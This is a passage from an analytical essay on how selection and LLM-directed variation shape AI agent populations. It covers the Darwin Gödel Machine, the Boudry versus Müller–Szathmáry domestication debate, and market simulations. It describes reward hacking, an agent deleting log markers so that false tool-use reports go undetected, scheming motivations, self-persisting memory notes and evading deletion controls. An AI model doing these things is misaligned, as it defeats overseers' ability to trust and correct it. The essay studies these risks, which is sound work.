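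At equal cost, evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of method and task. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, it won by 23% to 28%. The goal in that problem is to place points inside a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Oved and colleagues suggest that the problem allows a long series of improvements, so editing a good program keeps producing better ones. On the other tasks, the proposer's first attempts could already achieve most of what the search did.

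There are several reasons not to conclude that selection hardly matters:

- Choosing the best of several thousand samples is itself one round of very strong selection.
- The evolutionary runs were still improving where the comparison stopped, while sampling had mostly levelled off.
- Some tasks had little room for improvement. In circle packing, the best evolutionary runs ended at about the best result known, so a margin of 4% may have been nearly all that was available.
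- The answer depends on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution beat sampling by 53% to 59% on a data-transfer task where GPT-5 mini had shown almost no difference.

Selection also spread programs that exploited mistakes in the test. On a scheduling task, the top program scored five times the sampling baseline by scheduling only 3 of 300 transactions, and the scoring program accepted it. Only 3 of 120 runs ended with such a program as their best, but in the worst of them the 69 highest-ranked programs all used the same trick. After Oved and colleagues removed these programs, the method's fivefold lead shrank to 2%. A rare variant took over because selection favoured it strongly, as the fixation formula would predict for any variant with a large s, including one that exploits a mistake in the test.

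The same group asked in *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) whether a fixed number of proposals should be divided into many short runs or a few long ones. No single split was best in every case. With about 800 proposals for one task, one method did best with four runs of 196 steps, and another with 36 runs of 22 steps. On a different task, the method that ranked last with one run ranked first with forty. Conclusions drawn from a single run of each method, which are common in this field, are therefore unreliable.

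Noise can hide real differences between variants too. Gideoni and colleagues used three systems to design arrangements of model calls for answering competition mathematics questions. Each winner's accuracy fell by more than ten points on new questions, while the accuracy of a simple majority vote fell by about five. When the researchers evaluated the winners ten times instead of three, ShinkaEvolve's design had no clear advantage over the best independent sample. They estimate that reducing the noise to half a percentage point would take more than 60 evaluations per question, over 20 times the usual number. The drift threshold describes this limit, and using a language model to write the variants did not remove it.

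People can also contribute more than either the proposer or selection. When Gideoni and colleagues rewrote the uncertainty inequality so that the search covered a larger class of functions, every method improved the bound from 0.3521 to 0.3482. That gain is about twenty times AlphaEvolve's gain with the old formulation. Hints in the prompt also helped. ShinkaEvolve found a particular circle packing in all three runs with expert advice and in one of three without it.

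### Ten thousand agents and one proof

Large groups of AI agents have found solutions that required far more steps than any of these searches did. Live Science reported in "Why would you ruin your career?" (2026) that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours on the solution to the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem that OpenAI published on September 8, 2026. A single agent would need about a century to do the same amount of work. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

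A filter that accepted only complete proofs would reject all partial ones, so it could not guide blind variation toward a proof step by step. The result is therefore strong evidence that language models can reach solutions that depend on many steps at once. It is much weaker evidence about selection among variants, because the agents could have worked separately until one succeeded, divided the proof into parts, or copied and revised the most promising attempts, and only the last of these resembles evolution.

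Measuring the contribution of selection would require running the same agents with the same number of tokens while preventing promising attempts from spreading. Gideoni and colleagues mention a related comparison from 2026, in which a very simple pipeline was competitive with AlphaEvolve at finding proofs of open theorems.

A proof search differs from crossing a fitness valley in two other ways. A proof checker can confirm one lemma before the rest of the proof exists, so a search can get credit for partial progress. A search that begins with the right method also has far fewer steps left to find. In this case, the starting point is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

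### Valleys of known depth

None of these experiments compared how long a population takes to cross a fitness valley of known depth with blind proposals and with a model's proposals. Lehman and colleagues measured success in a single step. Wang and colleagues recorded the best score after a fixed number of rounds, rather than the time taken to cross a particular valley. It should be possible to locate valleys in the GB1 and TrpB landscapes, because other researchers had already measured nearly every variant in them. Siper and colleagues measured how much a program's behaviour changed, but not how much half of a two-part improvement would lower fitness. The estimate that a planning proposer can be 500,000 times faster therefore still rests on calculation.

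Such an experiment looks feasible with software. Suppose a population has 100 programs, and either of two edits alone lowers a program's copying rate by 5%, but both together raise it by 5%. If random errors make each edit once in 1,000 copies, and the edits have to arise in a fixed order, Ochs and Desai's formula gives an average wait of about 5,100 generations. That is about half a million program copies, few enough for a computer to score. If each edit alone lowers the copying rate by 10%, the wait rises to about 10,000 generations.

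A model that writes both edits in one revision should need the same time however deep the valley is, because the filter never tests a program with only one of them. If the model's time also grew with the depth of the valley, it would probably be making the edits one at a time and relying on the filter to keep the first. Experimenters could repeat the test with pairs of edits that programmers rarely make together, to measure how much of the model's advantage depends on the combination having appeared in its training data.

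## Whose aim the variation serves

A language model that can write both halves of the false-refund strategy in one revision can also leave both out. Fast search helps with whatever the proposer aims at, so we can't tell from the speed of the search whether it leads towards strategic misbehaviour or away from it. The direction depends on whether the proposer aims at what the developer intended, at the measured score or at its own persistence, and on what the deployment filter keeps.

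### Three aims and one filter

Suppose a firm copies its 100 customer-service agents every week according to their ratings, and a language model revises every copy. Agents that habitually overstate how well a task went have a selective advantage of s = 0.05.

If the model aims at what the firm intended, it won't write the habit on purpose, but it may do so by accident. At one accident per 1,000 revisions, a new carrier appears every ten weeks, and each has about a 9.5% chance of its copies taking over. A carrier whose copies will take over appears after about two years on average, and those copies need roughly two more years to spread through the whole fleet. The filter therefore accumulates side effects that inflate the ratings along with the real improvements. The model can prevent this if it detects the habit and removes it. Removing it from just under 5% of the copies that carry it cancels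 the advantage, and removing it from 10% would leave only about two agents in 100 with the habit at any time.

If the model aims at the ratings, it writes the habit deliberately, and the proposer and the filter both favor it. The harm depends on how closely the test matches the developer's intent. For a function that sorts a list, a thorough set of tests matches that intent almost exactly. Customer ratings can differ from it much more.

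A proposer could also aim to keep itself, or something it has written, in use. Suppose the model adds a note to an agent's memory with an instruction to preserve the note in future revisions. The note doesn't affect ratings, so a single copy of it would have a 1% chance of spreading to every agent by genetic drift alone. But if the model adds the note to 2% of the agent copies that lack it and never removes it, half the agents have it after about 35 weeks. The filter could keep the note from reaching every agent only if the note lowered an agent's copying rate by more than about 2%.

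A proposer with this aim also has a reason to write agents that score well, because the filter removes low scorers. The filter would then accumulate agents that do their jobs well during evaluation. Agents written to serve the firm would get similar scores, so scores alone are poor evidence against scheming.

### What selection favours and what is likely to arise

Some alignment researchers use the behavioral selection model to predict what will motivate an AI system after training. The model treats the system's decisions as the product of many internal patterns, each of which gains influence when the behaviour it causes leads training to reinforce it. A motivation is a pattern that favours actions expected to bring about some result. The model predicts which motivations will end up in control by combining how strongly training selects for each one with how likely each was to arise in the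 first place (its prior).

Take a coding agent whose reward depends on the number of tests it passes, including a few tests that are wrong. An agent motivated only to write correct code fails the wrong tests, so it earns less than the maximum. Several other kinds of motivation can earn the maximum:

- The agent may want the reward itself, or the influence that comes from being selected.
- It may be a schemer, which wants something that being deployed would make possible, such as long-term power, and seeks high reward as a means to it.
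- It may have a patchwork of narrow motivations, such as passing tests in one setting and pleasing a reviewer in another, that together produce the best-scoring behaviour.

Selection on behaviour can't distinguish between motivations that lead to the same behaviour, so which one a system ends up with depends on the prior. Researchers disagree about the prior. Some argue that schemers are likely because a great many long-term goals would give a system a reason to scheme. Others reply that counting possible goals proves little without knowing which ones neural networks tend to learn.

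Directed variation affects outcomes through the prior, which is how often each kind of variant arises. In a population of agents, the proposer sets this frequency, and the filter then determines how well each kind does. Multiplying the two gives the relative odds of each outcome, as it did for competing mutations.

If a language model writes genuine repairs 20 times as often as hard-coded answers, and the tests accept both, about 20 out of 21 accepted changes will be genuine repairs. A model that tends to write what the developer intended can therefore help a lot when the tests don't distinguish between the two.

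A language model's bias toward honest programs helps less when selection favors cheating ones. Suppose that a large population starts with 20 honest programs for every cheating one, and the cheating programs are copied 5% more often. They become as common as the honest ones after about 61 generations. Selection compounds, so it eventually outweighs a bias that affects only the starting population. But if the model rewrites every copy, its bias applies again in each generation and may be strong enough to keep cheating programs in the minority indefinitely.

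The behavioral selection model was designed for training a single network, so applying it to a fleet of agents is an analogy. The model is also harder to use when a system keeps learning after deployment, because selection may then favour different motivations from one month to the next.

### Reaching the wrong target sooner

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, calculate what a faster proposer does when its target is wrong. Each member of their population chooses one of two actions, and only one action pays off in each generation. If action A pays off with probability p, the population grows fastest when a share p of its members choose A. (If everyone chose the same action, the population would die out the first time that action failed.) When the share is f instead, the expected loss of growth per generation, measured in logarithms, is

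p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Lo and Zhao call this growth regret. In their example, p jumps from 0.4 to 0.6 when only one individual in 10,000 already behaves in a way that suits the new conditions. If the population adapts only as that individual's descendants spread, the regret takes about 145 generations to fall to 1% of its initial value. If the others also learn, closing a tenth of the remaining gap each generation and passing on what they learned, it takes 22 generations. If, before learning, they generate one variant that closes a random share of up to half the gap, it takes 6.2, and with ten variants to choose from it takes 3.9.

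This ranking is partly built into the model, since every variant moves towards the target. Lo and Zhao's result for a proposer with the wrong target is more informative. They prove that generating more variants then only brings the lineage to the wrong behaviour sooner. Its measured progress is exactly as fast as it would be towards the right target.

Suppose the proposer aims at 0.5 when the best value is 0.6. Its lineage gets very close to 0.5 within about six generations and stays there, with a quarter of the original regret. The rare lineage that behaved correctly all along now grows about 2% faster per generation, so it eventually takes over, but only reaches half the population after around 450 generations. If the proposer aims at 0.58, the correct lineage's advantage is only 0.08% per generation, and it takes about 11,000 generations to reach half the population.

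Even this slow correction requires that a correct variant still exists and that real results determine which agents reproduce. A firm that uses the same ratings to guide its proposer and its filter has no such independent check. Small errors are also the hardest to correct in a small fleet. An advantage of 0.08% is far below the drift threshold for 100 agents, so the better variant would most likely die out.

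### Dogs, pit bulls and AI

Hendrycks expects natural selection to make AI systems selfish. He points out that they have the variation, inheritance and unequal copying that the geneticist Richard Lewontin set as conditions for natural selection. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI systems meet these conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs meet the conditions too, they argue, yet breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient, often by killing aggressive animals or keeping them from breeding.

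Their argument uses a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space". Its dimensions include how accurately individuals are copied, how smooth the fitness landscape is, and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Typical biological populations are in one region of this space, with plentiful small variations, reliable inheritance and a fairly smooth landscape. A population can meet Lewontin's conditions and still be far from that region.

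Boudry and Friederich think AI development is very different from the kind of evolution that made animals selfish. Engineers make large changes at once and sometimes start again from scratch. They also borrow ideas from competing systems, which mixes the lines of descent. Most importantly, designers have some understanding of what a change will do, and they choose which systems to keep. The more that intelligent agents direct variation and selection, the less the process resembles that kind of evolution and the more it resembles domestication.

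Boudry and Friederich consider guidance of selection more consequential than guidance of variation. A breeder who selects for docility can produce a docile animal even from random variation. This fits the calculations above, in which a well-meaning proposer has to keep working against a filter that selects for the wrong thing.

Boudry and Friederich use "domestication" to mean only that humans control reproduction, and they are clear that it doesn't guarantee safety. People have bred some dogs to be vicious, and an army could select AI systems for lethality. Controlling reproduction also doesn't ensure that breeders get the trait they want. Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's observation that people can select only external and visible characteristics. A firm that selects agents on ratings may still breed agents that mislead customers, even though it controls every copy.

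They also consider an AI system that understands how people are selecting it and hides its selfishness. They reply that such a system must already be selfish, so the scenario can't explain where selfishness comes from. To count as Darwinian, the deception would have to build up over many generations, each slightly more selfish than the last, without the designers noticing and selecting against it. They know of no compelling reason to expect that.

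A planning proposer doesn't need many generations, however, because it can write a complete deceptive strategy in one revision. Boudry and Friederich would no longer call this natural selection, and they explicitly exclude such scenarios from their argument. Their case against the gradual, blind evolution of selfishness is strong, but it is much less reassuring about a proposer that aims at a flawed score, which can produce deceptive agents without any selfishness.

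### Breeders and ecosystems

Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry made the opposing case in *PNAS* in April 2026. Their abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, separates "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. The distinction resembles the one between domesticated and feral animals. The two sides disagree mainly about whether breeding stays safe and how near the ecosystem scenario is.

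They doubt that breeding stays safe partly because breeders of animals and plants mostly selected for traits such as fur or milk, which don't affect whether humans can control the organism, whereas developers select AI systems for cognitive ability. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the April paper argues that this selection will make the systems better at deceiving people and escaping control.

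The paper also predicts that AI will evolve faster than organisms, because it can inherit acquired traits and improve by design instead of waiting for useful mutations. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) describes one version of this, in which a model predicts which functions it will need and adds the code for them. This is directed variation that serves the system's own needs, and whether it is dangerous depends on whether those needs come from the task or from the system's survival.

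In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry answers that ability doesn't bring a desire to escape. Programmers have selected chess programs for ability for decades, and the programs are now far better than any human and no harder to control. The example shows that the link isn't automatic, but it is a weak guide to general agents, because skill at chess is useless for evading oversight, while skill at writing software and predicting people's reactions would help. Even so, the April paper's argument is more convincing about the ability to evade oversight than about the aim of doing so.

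The two sides also disagree about what happens when many people can copy and modify AI systems. The April paper compares this to an ecology, in which a firm may select for docility but later users select for engagement or for evading filters. Boudry compares it to medieval crops and dogs, which thousands of breeders shaped without a central plan. He adds that all the lineages are less likely to become selfish when breeders have different preferences. If someone breeds a harmful system, he attributes the harm to that person's aims rather than to blind selection. This settles who is responsible, but the same behaviour accumulates under a deployment filter whether it comes from a person's aims or from blind selection.

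They agree that systems reproducing without human control would be dangerous and hard to remove. The April paper warns that imperfect control selects for whatever escapes it, as antibiotics select for resistance. If a program deletes 90% of unauthorised copies, a variant that survives 11% of the time instead of 10% has an advantage of s = 0.1. If the program deletes 99%, a variant that survives 2% of the time instead of 1% has s = 1. Stricter control therefore gives the same one-point gain in survival ten times the advantage. But it also leaves fewer survivors in which that gain could arise, and at 99% deletion the population dies out if each survivor makes fewer than about 100 new copies. A planning proposer weakens that protection, because it can look for a way round the control without a large population.

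### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The sharpest disagreement over an actual system concerns the one described in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which is built from a coding agent that edits its own code. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks a parent from an archive, favouring agents with high test scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of itself. The copy joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code. The language model stays the same, so only the tools and instructions around it evolve.

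The best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of bug-fixing tasks, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Versions of the system without self-improvement or without the archive did worse.

Some of the changes served the score and the developers' intent equally well. In one, the agent learned to check each repair before submitting it and to start again, with up to three attempts, if the repair was empty or altered only the test files. Editing the tests alone doesn't fix the software, so the new behaviour would be better for both the benchmark score and a human user.

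In another case, a high score did not reflect the intended result. Agents sometimes falsely report using a tool, and the researchers had a check that detected this from markers in the logs. Lo and Zhao recount that one descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers, which left the false reports undetected. Zhang and colleagues saw this kind of gaming more often when the agents could see the checks. Knowing how the score works helps a proposer whether it aims at the score or at the intended result.

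The April paper treats the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards the ecosystem scenario because the agents improve their own ability to write code. Boudry disagrees, because humans chose the benchmarks that largely determine which agents reproduce, and no agent copies itself in the wild. The system's design supports him, since the agents could not change the rules that Zhang and colleagues set for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. But Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the system modify those rules in future, which would remove part of the human control that Boudry's argument relies on.

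The removed markers are a problem for the domestication argument even if the classification is right. The agent was fully domesticated, in that humans ran the whole process and could discard the agent at any time. It still did the opposite of what they wanted, without any selection for survival in the wild.

### The July exchange

A shorter version of Boudry's criticism appeared in *PNAS* in July 2026. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that breeding can go wrong because people can evaluate complex AI systems only by their behaviour, and such tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. A simple calculation supports their point about tests. If a system fails disastrously once in 10,000 uses, 1,000 tests will miss the failure about 90% of the time, and a developer would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it.

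Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, concedes that outward tests carry some risk, but points out that all breeders relied on them until recently, and shaped dogs for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. The comparison is less reassuring when a language model directs the variation, because the model can take the test into account, whereas a dog's mutations don't depend on how the breeder tests it. The model can also keep trying. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model could produce harmful training data that passed screening if it had enough attempts.

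Müller and colleagues argue that deception gives AI systems leverage over people, whether it evolved or came from training, and that the systems could use this leverage to gain further abilities, including self-replication. Boudry replies that language models only appear to deceive. In biology, a deceptive trait benefits the genes behind it, because their future numbers depend on whether the deception works. He sees no such feedback for a deployed language model, whose future copies don't depend on whom it deceives. He also distinguishes the lasting drives of evolved creatures from the narrow, temporary targets that programmers give to software.

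A deployment filter can supply the feedback that Boudry finds missing. If a firm copies the agents that customers rate highly, and customers give better ratings to agents that mislead them, an agent's future copies depend on successful deception. This can happen without any agent having a sense of self or a desire to survive. Boudry made a better argument against the worry in his earlier essay, where he noted that laboratories retrain models that behave deceptively, so deception tends to lower a model's chance of being kept. Such retraining protects against deception that people notice, but it also gives undetected deception an advantage over the kind that gets caught.

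Müller and colleagues argue that the ecosystem scenario could arrive soon. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledge that this ability didn't come from evolution. For the systems to evolve, their copies would also have to differ in heritable ways and persist long enough for selection to act on them. Boudry expects that some systems will eventually reproduce in the wild, but thinks defenders with well-behaved AI could contain them, much as security firms contain computer viruses.

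Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against irreversible harm. Boudry objects that the principle ignores the harm of forgoing a technology, and gives opposition to nuclear power as an example. But he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, so their policy positions are closer than his objection suggests. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeding and ecosystems until someone defines measurable thresholds for when a deployed system has become too capable of evolving.

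### Agents under selection for profit

Most of this debate relies on analogies. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that shows how selection for one trait can damage another. In each of 25 rounds, all 20 agents received the same new arithmetic problem. The agents all used the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, which are their standing instructions.

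Every agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for each answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500. In another, wrong answers cost nothing, but each token of output cost 1. When an agent went bankrupt, the program chose one of the five most profitable agents, and the language model rewrote that agent's prompt "with variation" to create a replacement. Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts received information about payments or results. In a neutral condition, the program removed two agents at random each round and chose parents at random. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times.

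| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Charging for tokens made the agents much less accurate, although accuracy had no effect on their income. An agent that used 310 tokens per answer lost 210 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round. The survivors had prompts to answer silently and quickly, and the model usually got the sum wrong when it didn't write out its working. Across all 1,751 agents, the correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82.

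This collapse appears in the Price equation as a negative selection term for accuracy, because accurate agents used more tokens and so went bankrupt sooner. The April paper's concern about capability and control has the same form. If more capable agents are also harder to control, selecting for capability will make the population harder to control, even though nobody selects for that. The experiment shows that such a side effect can be large, but it doesn't measure the correlation between capability and difficulty of control.

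In the neutral condition, which roughly shows what the proposer contributed, accuracy rose by 29 percentage points without any selection. This may be because the model tends to write more elaborate prompts, but with only ten runs it could also be chance. If the rise was real, the proposer's tendency accounted for about half the improvement in the market that fined errors, and selection completely overcame it in the market that charged for tokens.

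Accuracy isn't usually considered a safety behaviour, and a proposer without information about the market isn't directed at any of the three targets. The experiment is therefore best read as showing what a filter can do by itself. A useful extension would be to tell the rewriting model to keep the agents accurate, then measure how high the token charge must be before accuracy collapses despite that instruction.

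In other experiments, the agents or a helper model aimed at success. Pilgrim and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Ying and colleagues in which agents bid for contracts, reflected on the results and rewrote their own instructions. The agents developed ways to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so. The change came entirely from revision aimed at the score, because there was no selection between agents. In a 2026 experiment by Tian, a language model wrote strategic guidance that two competing agents used to coordinate their prices. El and Zou found in 2025 that training models to win an audience's approval in a competitive setting also increased harmful behaviour.

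A 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes suggests that the model proposing strategies can matter as much as the rule that selects among them. Language-model agents played a game in which they could donate resources to one another. In each of ten generations, the better-scoring half survived, and new agents wrote their strategies after reading advice from the survivors. Under the same survival rule, cooperation increased when the agents were based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably increase with Gemini 1.5, and decreased with GPT-4o. However, the models both wrote the strategies and played the game, and there was no condition without selection, so the results don't show how much of the difference came from what the models proposed and how much from how they played.
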